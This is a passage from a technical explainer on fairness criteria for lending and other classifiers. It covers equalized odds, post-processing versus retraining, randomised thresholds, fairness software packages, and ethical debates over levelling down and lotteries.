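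Under a single threshold or the maximum-profit rule, Black non-defaulters have a harder time getting loans than other non-defaulters. Equal opportunity closes this gap. The best shared rate lies between the groups' preferred rates, so non-defaulters in the group that had the lowest rate get more loans, and those in the group that had the highest rate get fewer. Under equal opportunity, defaulters in minority groups also get loans more easily than white defaulters. Equalized odds removes that difference too, but makes the lender more cautious with applicants of every race. Under demographic parity, Black non-defaulters qualify more easily than other non-defaulters.

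The 100% benchmark is questionable because it assumes a lender that maximises profit separately by race. The Federal Reserve found that, at similar scores, Black borrowers defaulted more often on average than other groups, and Asian borrowers performed better than their scores predicted. Such a lender would therefore generally demand higher scores from Black applicants. A single threshold for everyone is a more natural comparison. Equal opportunity costs about 6.5% of the profit a single threshold would earn, and equalized odds costs about 19%.

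The Federal Reserve's staff also tested whether items in the credit files were proxies for race. They built their own scoring model and re-estimated its weights using people of only one race. Scores barely changed, which suggests that the items weren't proxies. This makes poor prediction a more likely explanation for the gap than a hidden racial penalty, although the staff did not test TransRisk itself.

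The profit figures are poor forecasts for a lender today because the data are more than twenty years old and record default on any of a person's accounts, rather than on the loan the lender is considering. At the common cutoff of 620, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because its higher default rate makes the difference between the two criteria easier to see. If the lender instead broke even at a 2% default rate, a bad loan would cost it 49 times what it earned on a good one, and the five profit figures could be quite different.

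The measure is even broader than the 2016 description implies, because the Federal Reserve's definition, which Responsibly quotes, also includes people who had a new public record item or a new account with a collection agency. According to the Federal Reserve, only 86% of the 301,536 records contained a credit account, so the total is the number of credit records, not borrowers. The lender in the study also can't charge riskier applicants more, though actual interest rates fell as scores rose. The study is good evidence that equalized odds can cost much more than equal opportunity when a score predicts unevenly, but it is little help in estimating either cost for a particular bank.

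### Allowing some slack

Slack works for scores much as it does for yes/no decisions. In Cruz and Hardt's program, each group has its own point, and no two groups may differ by more than the slack, r, in either rate. For the two loan groups, the bank minimises the expected number of errors

500f_A + 500(1 − t_A) + 600f_B + 400(1 − t_B)

subject to three kinds of condition:

- each group's point (f, t) lies in that group's hull;
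- f_A and f_B differ by at most r;
- t_A and t_B differ by at most r.

A score computed on a finite number of people gives a hull with straight edges. Each edge corresponds to a linear inequality, so the problem is still a linear program. Each additional group adds one more point.

The table shows the solutions for the loan example. The last column gives the share of group A whose score the coin-toss method would ignore.

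| Slack r | Group A | Group B | Accuracy | Group A decided by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.60) | (0.30, 0.60) | 65.5% | 44% |
| 0.05 | (0.25, 0.65) | (0.30, 0.60) | 68.0% | 30% |
| 0.10 | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.30, 0.60) | 70.5% | 17% |
| 0.15 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.35, 0.65) | 72.5% | 0% |
| 0.20 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.30, 0.60) | 73.0% | 0% |

At first, the slack lets group A recover some of the accuracy it lost, and fewer of its members have their loans decided at random. At r = 0.15, group A has all its original decisions back, and the bank instead lends to 50 more people in group B. These 50 come from the 200 applicants who score 0.40, so the bank would still have to choose among them at random. If the score were continuous, the bank could rank them and use a fixed cutoff.

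In an example from Cruz and Hardt, the shared point under exact equality lies beneath the curves of all but one group, so those groups need randomised thresholds. With a slack of 0.05, every group's best point is on the edge of its own hull and randomisation is no longer necessary. In the loan example, the same slack removes only about a third of the randomised decisions. The slack needed to remove them all depends on how far apart the groups' curves are.

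A small slack allows a disparity that would be hard to distinguish from chance, which alone produces gaps of about 0.03 in a sample the size of the bank's. But a slack of 0.15 leaves three quarters of the original true-positive gap. The bank should base r on the largest disparity it can justify, not on the point at which lotteries become unnecessary.

### What the software implements

Three open-source packages offer versions of these methods, and they differ in ways that affect the result:

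| Package | Input | Number of groups | Slack for equalized odds | Separate costs for the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| error-parity | scores | two or more | yes | yes |
| Fairlearn | scores or yes/no decisions | two or more | no | no |
| AIF360 | yes/no decisions | two | no | no |

The error-parity package comes closest to the method described here. According to its *Core concepts*, it can equalise both error rates, either one alone, or approval rates. By default it measures the equalized odds gap as the larger of the two error-rate differences, but a user can choose their sum or the straight-line distance between the groups' points. For the bank's original decisions, these measures are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.22, so a tolerance of 0.25 would require a change only under the sum. The package also accepts a seed for its random draws, but in the published source code the seed determines which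 rule decides each case and not the result of the coin toss that ignores the score. Reproducing a run requires fixing the random-number generator behind that toss separately.

Fairlearn added slack in version 0.13.0, released in October 2025 according to piwheels' *fairlearn* release listing. Its documentation lists slack for every criterion except equalized odds. For equalized odds, Fairlearn can maximise either ordinary accuracy or balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of people with Y = 0 who get a no. Balanced accuracy ignores base rates, so it has the same weakness as the 2016 formula. In the loan example, (0.30, 0.60) and (0.50, 0.80) have the same balanced accuracy, although the bank makes 40 more errors at (0.50, 0.80).

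The equalized odds method in IBM's toolkit AIF360 is the four-probability adjustment of yes/no decisions. A bank that has a finer score but gives the method only the decisions based on it loses the advantages of separate thresholds. AIF360's *Algorithms* lists two methods that do use scores. One is Pleiss and colleagues' technique for equalising a single error cost while keeping calibration. The other, reject option classification, takes the people closest to the cutoff and gives a yes to those in the disadvantaged group and a no to those in the advantaged group. This amounts to using a separate fixed cutoff for each group, which can't generally equalise both error rates.

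All of these equalized odds tools adjust decisions differently by group, so they need each person's group at the time of the decision. Xian and Zhao (2024) developed a method that also works without that information. It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group and uses a weighted sum of those probabilities to adjust the model's score. A linear program sets the weights, as it does for the bank. The method can also handle predictions with more than two possible outcomes.

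## How much accuracy the adjustment loses, and when retraining does better

Post-processing can lose accuracy for two reasons. First, the criterion may rule out the most accurate decisions, which limits the accuracy of any classifier that satisfies it. Second, post-processing uses only the original classifier's output and the person's group, so it may lose accuracy by ignoring the rest of the person's record. Retraining on the same data can recover only the second loss.

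The bank's original decisions were 73% accurate. Under equal opportunity, the best adjustment of the yes/no decisions lowered accuracy to 69.25%, while separate thresholds on the finer score lowered it only to 71%. If that score already captures all the information in the file about repayment, equal opportunity itself accounts for two percentage points of the loss, and the coarse yes/no output accounts for another 1.75. Under equalized odds, accuracy was 65.5% with either input. Under the same assumption, the criterion accounts for the whole drop of 7.5 points, and retraining on the same data would not reduce it.

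### Why a Bayes-optimal score is enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that the second loss is zero if post-processing starts from the Bayes-optimal score. For any loss function and any oblivious criterion, the best rule that satisfies the criterion depends only on that score and the person's group.

The proof shows how the bank can imitate any rival classifier that uses the whole file and satisfies equalized odds. For each applicant, the bank picks a random person from the same group with the same score, and gives the applicant the decision the rival would give that person. The bank then approves the same share of people as the rival at every score in each group. Because the score is the true chance of repaying given the whole file, people in the same group with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever of them the bank approves. The bank therefore has the same error rates and expected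 loss as the rival.

For example, suppose that among the people in group B who score 0.40, the rival approves only the 30% who own cars. If the score is Bayes-optimal, car owners with that score repay 40% of the time, like the others, so approving a random 30% does equally well. If the car owners repay more often, the score leaves out information that car ownership gives about repayment, and the rival may have an advantage.

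Actual scores are only estimates, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss for a score that is close to Bayes-optimal. They compare the share of people above each threshold under the two scores, for each combination of group and true outcome, and call the largest difference d. For losses between 0 and 1, the loss from post-processing the actual score is at most 2√2 × d (about 2.83d) higher than the loss from the best rule that satisfies the criterion. If d is 0.02, it is at most 5.7 percentage points higher.

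The argument is geometric:

1. The same threshold on the two scores gives two points on the ROC plot. Their false-positive rates differ by at most d, and so do their true-positive rates, so the points are at most √2 × d apart.
2. Each group can therefore use the actual score to get within √2 × d of the best shared point.
3. The two groups may reach different points. But each group can also reach every point on the straight lines from its own point to (0, 0) and to (1, 1). A line from one group's point to (0, 0) and a line from the other's to (1, 1) cross at a point that both can reach, at most 2d from the best shared point. (If the lines don't cross, both groups can already reach one of the two original points.)
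4. Moving a point changes the expected loss by at most √2 times the distance moved, which gives 2√2 × d.

For the ordinary error rate, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. If we take the best shared point, raise its false-positive rate by d and lower its true-positive rate by d, every group can reach the new point with the actual score. This change misclassifies an additional share d of defaulters and the same share of good payers, so the overall error rate rises by d. When d is 0.02, the loss is at most 2 percentage points instead of 5.7.

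The bank can't calculate either bound, because nobody knows the true probabilities. The distance from the Bayes-optimal score can also make a score look worse than it is. Post-processing gives each group its own thresholds, so only the ranking of people within a group matters. A score equal to half of each person's true chance of repaying would be far from Bayes-optimal by this measure, but post-processing would lose no accuracy by using it.

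### When the classifier discards a useful feature

These guarantees apply to scores. Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which post-processing the most accurate yes/no classifier does no better than tossing a coin, even though there is a good classifier that satisfies equalized odds.

Half of all applicants would repay. Group membership (1 or 0) matches the outcome 95% of the time, and a neutral feature matches it 90% of the time. The feature is neutral in the sense that, among people with the same outcome, it has no connection with the group. With 2,000 applicants, the numbers are:

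| Group | Neutral feature | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 855 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 95 | 45 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 855 | 0.01 |

The most accurate yes/no classifier approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error rate of 5%. It doesn't use the neutral feature, because even the less promising members of group 1 repay 68% of the time. Its decisions therefore give the post-processor no information beyond group membership. The post-processor can only set one chance of approval for each group, and equalized odds requires the two chances to be the same, which results in an error rate of 50% whatever the chance is.

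But approving people by the neutral feature alone would give both groups a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, which satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 10%. In this example, the criterion adds 5 percentage points to the error rate, and relying on the yes/no output adds another 40.

With a probability score, the bank could have avoided the problem by setting a threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0, which would approve exactly the people the neutral feature favours. The yes/no classifier doesn't separate these people from the rest of their group, because both scores in each group fall on the same side of 50%.

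Whether a model keeps such distinctions depends on how it is trained. Training that counts only wrong decisions ignores how far people are from the cutoff. Woodworth and colleagues show that the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has the same problem. Squared error avoids it, because it is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probability. They also note that the 2016 guarantee extends to any strictly convex loss, provided that training finds the best possible predictor.

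That proviso matters. In a second example with the same population, Woodworth and colleagues train with squared error but restrict the model to a linear formula with few features. If there is room for only one, the best formula uses the group, which predicts slightly better than the neutral feature. The score then has one value per group, and post-processing can only give everyone the same prediction, with a squared error of 0.25. A formula using the neutral feature would have satisfied equalized odds with a squared error of 0.09. A bank that insists on a very short scorecard could have the same problem. (Hiding the group from the model would work in both examples, but only because the remaining feature is neutral. Most real files contain proxies.)

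Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to take the criterion into account. They propose training a classifier on half the data, with a limit on its gap, and post-processing the result on the other half. For a given amount of data, the procedure's guarantees are within a constant factor of the best possible. But the training step is computationally intractable in general, so they also propose a weaker version of equalized odds that constrains only averages and correlations and is practical for linear models.

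*Attainability and Optimality* proves more generally that a classifier trained under equalized odds with all the available features does at least as well as a post-processed one. The trained classifier can distinguish between people whom an adjustment of yes/no decisions has to treat alike. This is compatible with the 2016 theorem that the advantage disappears when post-processing starts from a Bayes-optimal score.

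### A test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt ran the main test of whether real data resemble the counterexample. They used six datasets, each with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. Five came from the American Community Survey, and the outcomes to predict were income, employment, commuting time, address changes and health insurance coverage. The sixth came from a survey of healthcare use. They ran the five American Community Survey tasks twice, once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest, which made 11 evaluation tasks in total.

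For each task, they trained 1,000 models, using 20 methods with 50 random settings each. Each method used one of four standard types of model, alone or with one of five fairness techniques. Two of the techniques alter the data before training, and three alter the training itself.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers usually required it to equalise the error rates exactly, while competing methods left some gap. Allowing every method the same gap fixes this. Researchers also compared methods built on different models, so a fairness technique could look good just because its underlying model predicted better.

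They address the second problem by "unprocessing", which means taking a finished model, including one trained for fairness, and choosing each group's threshold purely to maximise accuracy. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness constraint. Suppose one model is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.30, and another, trained for fairness, is 78% accurate with a gap of 0.10. Neither is better on both accuracy and gap. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 79%, the first model has the better scores, and post-processing it to a gap of 0.10 should give an accuracy of at least 78%.

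For each task, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its fairness. They post-processed it at many levels of slack and compared the results with all 1,000 models on new data. In every task and at every level of slack, the post-processed model matched or beat every alternative, within 95% confidence intervals.

Fairness techniques still helped produce good scores. In the main census experiments, ordinary gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) gave the best scores for income and health insurance. In the other three tasks, gradient boosting combined with a fairness technique did better. Extra computation may be one reason, since one of the techniques took about ten times as long to train as gradient boosting alone. These results support searching widely for the most accurate scores, including among models trained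 for fairness, and then post-processing the best model.

Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data, for which gradient boosting probably gives scores close to Bayes-optimal. Scores from images or text may be further from optimal. They could test only methods with usable public code, and a match within confidence intervals doesn't rule out small advantages. Their post-processing also sets a threshold for each group, so an organisation that can't use group membership when it makes decisions can't rely on the result.

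Even so, it is good evidence that the counterexample is unusual in this kind of data. Xian and Zhao (2024) interpret it the same way in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*.

### What randomness contributes

Without a fairness constraint, random decisions never improve accuracy, because a fixed cutoff on the Bayes-optimal score is already the most accurate rule. Under equalized odds, however, randomness may be needed, because when the data contain only a few combinations of features, a useful fixed yes/no rule could usually match both error rates across groups only by coincidence.

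*Attainability and Optimality* shows that the problem can be worse for numerical predictions, such as a person's income. In one common linear model, where at most one of the two sources of noise is normally distributed, no linear formula that uses the available feature can satisfy equalized odds, even with unlimited data. If predictions may include a random element, then under mild assumptions there is a predictor that satisfies equalized odds and is still informative.

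*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a small example of how random decisions can also improve accuracy. The example uses demographic parity and can be restated with eight applicants. The four in the first group have identical files, and three of them would repay. In the second group, two applicants have good files, one of whom would repay. The other two have poor files, and both would default.

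A fixed rule must approve all or none of the first group, because their files are identical. To keep the approval rates equal, it must do the same in the second group, and either way it gets four of the eight decisions wrong. A random rule can approve each member of the first group with probability one half and approve the two good files in the second. Both approval rates are then 50%, and the expected number of errors is three.

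The lottery helps here only because a fixed rule must treat people with identical files the same way. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best randomised rule needs a lottery at no more than one score in each group. Their result covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false-positive rates, when each is imposed alone. With a finer score, fewer people share each value, so the lottery applies to fewer people and has less advantage over a fixed rule.

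Equalized odds can require much more randomness because it constrains two rates at once. In the loan example, group A has to operate well below its own ROC curve, and a finer score doesn't change that. In *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) add a penalty to the loss of each possible decision for its effect on the constraints. They prove that the best rule randomises a person's decision only between options tied for the lowest total loss.

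In group A, the charges leave the bank indifferent between approving and refusing any applicant, whatever their score. Otherwise, the bank could do better by moving the group to the edge of the region it can reach. This is why the three lotteries compared earlier were equally accurate, although they treated the strongest applicants very differently. Randomness therefore serves only to divide tied applicants, and the hashed customer numbers suggested earlier would do this as well as fresh draws.

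A rule can avoid randomisation if it uses estimates of group membership instead of actual membership. In *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) start from the most accurate unconstrained decisions and work out which ones to reverse. Each person gets a "bias score", which is the effect of reversing their decision on the gap between the groups, divided by the resulting loss of accuracy. For equal opportunity, the rule reverses decisions whose bias score is beyond a threshold. Equalized odds uses two bias scores, one for each error rate, and the rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two exceeds 1.

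Chen and colleagues prove that this fixed rule is the most accurate possible if the bias scores vary continuously. When the rule knows the group for certain, both bias scores depend only on the person's chance of repaying. Everyone in a group can then fall exactly on the boundary between keeping and reversing a decision, as in group A, so the bank needs a lottery again. When the rule has to infer the group from other features, people with the same chance of repaying usually get different bias scores, so the rule can decide between them without a lottery.

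Tightening the constraint can undo some reversals as well as add new ones. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the rule reversed some decisions when the tolerated gap was 0.15 but restored them when it was 0.01. So under equalized odds, no single ranking shows which decisions most need correction.

### Newer methods and the losses they report

Xian and Zhao's method also relies on estimated group membership, and it gives a fixed rule unless there are ties. It is easier to fit than Chen and colleagues' rule, which requires a search that takes exponentially longer as the number of constraints grows.

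In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) first choose a pair of error rates for each group from the region its ROC curve allows, then build a rule that produces those rates. This lets them add criteria such as equal precision, which is not linear in the error rates. To handle equal precision, they guess a value for all groups to share, which makes the problem a linear program, and then repeat the process with other guesses.

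The table compares the accuracy of several rules over 50 runs with a small neural network. The target for each constrained rule was to keep gaps to at most 0.05. The "four criteria" are equal approval rates, true-positive rates, false-positive rates and precision.

| Rule | COMPAS, two groups | Census income, five groups |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68% | 79% |
| Equalized odds, by Xian and Zhao's method | 67% | 78% |
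| Four criteria, by Jiang and Dobriban's method | 61% | 69% |
| Four criteria, best result possible with the same scores | 62% | 69% |

Enforcing equalized odds lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on both datasets, although the rule did not fully meet the criterion. The gap in true-positive rates fell from 0.27 to 0.09 on COMPAS and from 0.24 to 0.06 on the income data. The gap in precision widened from 0.07 to 0.14 on COMPAS and from 0.23 to 0.33 on the income data.

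Requiring all four criteria lowered accuracy by 7 and 10 points. The last row comes from a rule that chose its error rates using the test data, which no real decision maker could do. Jiang and Dobriban's method came within a point of that rule's accuracy, so nearly all the loss comes from imposing the criteria on those scores, and a better adjustment would recover very little. A more demanding combination lowered accuracy much more. When they required true-positive rates, precision and false omission rates each to differ by no more than 0.10 between groups on the income data, accuracy fell from 78% to 57%.

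Jiang and Dobriban also report few "interventions", about 6% of decisions for COMPAS and 3% for income. They count only the random changes made after they have moved the thresholds, so these figures leave out the decisions changed by moving them. The full adjustment must change at least 10% of decisions for accuracy to fall by 10 points.

A one-point loss of accuracy may still matter a lot if one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the credit-score study, equalized odds cost the lender about a fifth of its maximum profit.

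In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most direct recent comparison of retraining and adjustment. They derive the most accurate classifier under several fairness criteria, for any number of outcomes, and then approximate it in two ways, during training and by post-processing. Neither version needs a person's group to make a decision. In theory, both approach the same best trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the amount of data grows.

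The post-processing version uses a small amount of randomness to make the mathematics tractable. A setting called the temperature controls how often the rule departs from its best option. With four possible outcomes and a temperature of 0.01, the randomness raises the error rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. Lowering the temperature makes the rule almost deterministic but weakens the guarantee against errors in the estimated probabilities.

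Zhang and colleagues experimented on three tabular datasets and one of face images, and found that imposing a constraint usually reduced accuracy. The exception was an older census dataset, on which equalized odds sometimes increased accuracy, especially when they applied the constraint during training. A constraint can't make the best possible model more accurate, so the original model must have been less accurate than it could have been. They also tried training with a constraint and then post-processing the result, much like the sequence Woodworth and colleagues proposed. The combination usually performed between the two methods used separately.

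### Deciding whether to retrain

These results suggest an order of work for someone who has decided to impose one of the criteria:

1. Get a probability score instead of a yes/no output. Try several flexible models, including some trained with fairness techniques, and keep the one that is most accurate after unprocessing.
2. Post-process that score with the chosen slack, and measure the loss of accuracy on new data.
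3. Check whether the score has missed anything. Among people in the same group with nearly the same score, no recorded feature should still predict the outcome. If one does, improve the score before adjusting it again.
4. Train with the constraint if a good score is out of reach, for instance because the model may use only a few variables. Where the law or missing data rule out using the group at the time of the decision, compare constrained training with a post-processing method that relies on estimated membership.
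5. If the check in step 3 finds nothing and the loss is still too large, stop retraining on the same data. The remaining options are to collect better data on the group with the lowest ROC curve, allow more slack, or require only equal opportunity.

If the bank's finer score passes the check in step 3, the bank would do better to spend its money on fuller credit records for group B than on another round of training.

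## What random adjustment does to individuals

Two rules can have the same accuracy and the same error rates in every group and still treat a particular applicant very differently, as the bank's three lotteries for group A did.

### Similar applicants, different chances

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, fitted the two-threshold method to the 2003 credit data, where scores run from 0 to 100. Under the fitted rule, white applicants who score below 25 never get a loan, those who score 50 or above always do, and those in between have a 50% chance. A white applicant who scores 25 therefore has the same chance as one who scores 49.5, although the first is 6.6 times more likely to default. A white applicant who scores 24.5 has no chance, although they are only 1.03 times more likely to default than the one who scores 25. Black applicants who score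 between 23.5 and 85 have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has at any score.

One objection to this rule comes from individual fairness, the principle that a decision maker should treat similar people similarly. Cynthia Dwork and others gave it a mathematical form in 2012. Applied to scores, it requires a fixed number L such that, for any two people in the same group with scores r and s,

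|chance at r − chance at s| ≤ L × |r − s|

L, called the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast a person's chance can change as the score changes. A jump breaks any such limit. White applicants at 24.5 and 25 are half a point apart and their chances differ by 0.5, so L must be at least 1. For applicants at 24.99 and 25, L must be at least 50, and the required value grows without bound as the lower score approaches 25.

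Small and colleagues call their other objection "individual odds". Their criterion requires that any chance of approval available at some score in one group also be available at some score in every other group. The fitted rule fails because white applicants can have chances of 0%, 50% or 100%, while Black applicants can have 0%, 97.2% or 100%. The criterion is weak, as the paper acknowledges, because it compares only the lists of available chances. A rule could meet it by giving a 97.2% chance to very weak applicants in one group and only to very strong ones in another.

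An ordinary cutoff has a bigger jump, from 0 to 100%, so the jump is a poor argument against lotteries in particular. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study the case where people can spend resources to improve their features. With a fixed cutoff, someone just close enough to reach it does so and gets a yes, while an almost identical person slightly further away gives up. Zuo and Khalili prove that under mild conditions every useful fixed cutoff violates individual fairness, both in the decisions and in what people spend. A random threshold can satisfy individual fairness if the draw is spread out enough that no narrow range of thresholds is too likely. Hardt and colleagues' method draws the threshold from only two values, so it still has two smaller jumps.

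### A chance that rises with the score

As a remedy, Small and colleagues propose a chance that rises continuously from 0% at a lower threshold to 100% at an upper one. They try four curve shapes, refitting the thresholds for each so that the groups' error rates still match. The simplest is two straight lines that meet between the thresholds. The table compares it with the original flat lottery, using the thresholds they report. Each cell gives the flat lottery's chance first, then the rising one's.

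| Score | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0%, then 19% | 97%, then 83% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| 25 | 50%, then 19% | 97%, then 84% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| 40 | 50%, then 47% | 97%, then 98% | 100%, then 100% | 73%, then 82% |
| 49.5 | 50%, then 89% | 97%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 90% |

White applicants at 24.5 and 25 now have almost the same chance, and the one at 49.5 has a much better chance than either. Across the four curves, no group's accuracy moved by more than 0.016 percentage points from about 82%, and the gap in error rates stayed below 0.0002, compared with 0.28 when each group had its most accurate cutoff. The results were similar for COMPAS scores, with defendants grouped by race and sex. Accuracy hardly changes because any rule that puts a group at the same point on the ROC plot has the same accuracy for that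 group.

For the same reason, smoothing can't reduce the number of mistakes. It only moves them between people. In the loan example, the bank could replace the flat lottery for group A with a rising one:

| Score in group A | Applicants | Flat chance | Rising chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 150 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.76 | 350 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.26 | 250 | 50% | 34% |
| 0.14 | 250 | 0% | 10% |

Both rules approve 300 good payers and 150 defaulters on average. The rising lottery gives higher scorers in the middle a better chance of approval, but it also refuses a fifth of the strongest applicants and lends to a tenth of the weakest. Chance decides 600 cases under the flat lottery and all 1,000 under the rising one. Chance also affects a wider range of scores for the white group in the credit data, where the range grows from 25 points to 42.5 when the probability of approval rises in a straight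 line.

A finite L can also be large. Under the straight-line rule, a Black applicant's chance rises from 0 at a score of 20.5 to 83% at about 24, or about 22 percentage points per point of score. Someone who misses a payment and loses a few points might notice little difference between this rule and a cutoff.

Hispanic applicants keep a single cutoff, at 30. Their ROC curve is the lowest at the point all groups must share, so that point has to lie on their curve, which requires a fixed cutoff. Making their chances of approval rise gradually with score would put them below the curve, and every other group would have to match that lower point. So two Hispanic applicants on either side of 30 still get opposite decisions, and none can have the 19% or 84% chances available in other groups. Across all four groups, the remedy therefore fails both of the paper's criteria.

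The largest differences in the credit table are between groups. At a score of 25, a Black applicant has an 84% chance of approval, a white applicant 19%, and a Hispanic or Asian applicant none. Individual fairness, as Small and colleagues apply it, doesn't cover these differences, because they don't count people from different groups as similar. An applicant refused at 25 may well feel similar enough to an approved applicant from another group with the same score to deserve the same treatment.

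### Levelling down

Rearranging the chances within group A also doesn't help group B. Weerts and colleagues point out that new thresholds can't make a score more informative about the group it predicts worst. Where one group's ROC curve is below the other's throughout, equalized odds requires worse decisions about the better-predicted group. Philosophers call this levelling down. The usual objection, which Derek Parfit made famous, is that such equality can hardly be an improvement if it benefits nobody.

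Whether anybody gains depends on whether the good is limited. In one of Weerts and colleagues' examples, an employer can interview a limited number of candidates, so wrongly rejecting someone from the advantaged group frees a place for someone else. A past injustice might give the disadvantaged group a claim to that place. In another example, a model decides who gets preventive treatment for a deadly disease. Missing more cases in one group doesn't help patients in the other.

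If the bank can lend to everyone it considers a good risk, it is in the same position as the doctors. It revokes 150 approvals in group A, and group B gets no extra loans. Suppose instead that it has money for exactly the 920 loans it now makes. The best shared point that uses all the money is (0.325, 0.625), which moves 25 loans from group A to group B. Ten of these extra loans go to good payers. In group A, about 88 fewer good payers get loans, because the bank has also become worse at identifying them. Even when places are limited, one group can gain much less than the other loses.

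Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) make this objection in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* using an imagined lung-cancer screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can first reclassify the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes would cause more false alarms than the hospital can accept, and a gap may remain. The hospital can still close it by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk, but then more of their cancers go undetected and no Black patient is better off.

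Equal opportunity tends to lead to that second step, because the most accurate way to satisfy it is often to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they meet. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn's guide, raising the maximum depth of its decision trees from 4 to 10, and found this under all three criteria they tried. They also cite a review by Dominik Zietlow and others of fairness methods for image recognition, in which most methods narrowed the gap in true-positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

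The size of the gap alone does not show how each group's rate changed. If the bank announced that its true-positive gap had fallen from 0.20 to zero, readers could not tell whether group B's rate had risen to 0.80 or group A's had fallen to 0.60. Publishing each group's rates before and after the adjustment would show which had happened.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate that every group must reach. Suppose a regulator required a true-positive rate of at least 0.80 in both groups. With its finer score, the bank would lower group B's cutoff to 0.40, and nobody would lose a loan. This is also the bank's cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity, so equal opportunity doesn't always level down. A minimum rate rules out levelling down as long as the bank doesn't make a group that is already above the minimum worse off. But a minimum true-positive rate doesn't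 limit the extra loans to defaulters.

### The reply from incentives

The main defence of levelling down, made in the 2016 proposal and repeated by Small and colleagues, is that it gives the model's owner an incentive to get better data. On this view, the bank's worse decisions about group A are a temporary penalty, and both groups eventually get good predictions.

In a real case with the same structure, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during the dispute over same-sex marriage, until the courts had ruled on the state's marriage law. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this kind of levelling down defensible because it was temporary and the people it was meant to help understood it as support. The other kind they consider defensible removes an unjustified advantage, such as the outsized budgets of men's sports programmes at American colleges, where there isn't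 enough money to raise everyone to the same level.

The defence works best if the owner suffers most of the harm and can quickly improve the predictions. A lender loses profit on each revoked loan to a good payer, and some of those applicants can borrow elsewhere. In the screening example, patients are harmed by missed cancers, while the hospital may suffer little. The defence also fails if the missing information can't be bought, as with credit histories that are short because nobody lent to the person before, since the penalty then has no end date. A regulator relying on this argument should set a deadline and check whether the score for the worse-predicted group has improved.

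### Whether a lottery can be fair

Even a temporary lottery has to be justified to the people who lose it. Weerts and colleagues describe several objections to deciding by lottery. People expect a good decision to rest on reasons, and the bank could give a refused applicant in group A no reason except the group and the draw. People also expect the same facts to lead to the same result. A draw makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for the outcome, and research on attitudes suggests that people are less willing to accept coin tosses as the stakes rise.

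The best case for randomising comes from Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives both claims some weight. Broome adds that if people with equal claims deserve equal chances, someone with a slightly weaker claim can hardly deserve none. This leads to a weighted lottery, in which everyone with a claim gets some chance and those with stronger claims get better chances.

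Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could give a medicine to someone who would lose only a finger without it, while another patient died. In a version by Jain and colleagues, two patients need the same kidney. One has a 99% chance of surviving the transplant and the other has a 1% chance, and it would be seriously unfair if the second won. To avoid this, they propose giving some places outright to the strongest claimants, excluding the weakest, and holding a weighted lottery for the people near the cutoff.

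They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, covering 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help. The hypothetical programme had places for a quarter of them, meant for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Giving the places to those with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Awarding half the places that way and the rest by weighted lottery near the cutoff lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

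Another version based the lottery on disagreement between models. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data. Everyone whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's chance was weighted by how many models put them there. With random forests, the lottery decided 32% of the places, with a loss of 0.2 points. These small losses suggest that a strict ranking near the cutoff is often false precision.

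Lotteries can also help people who would otherwise be rejected everywhere. More than 60 of America's 100 largest companies use the same vendor of hiring software, so an applicant whom one company's model ranks low may rank low at many others. In simulations with three or more employers, a lottery that lowered each employer's expected success by about 2% cut the share of applicants rejected by every employer by more than 20%. The two lenders described earlier, who rely on the same thin credit file, create the same problem, and independent draws would reduce it.

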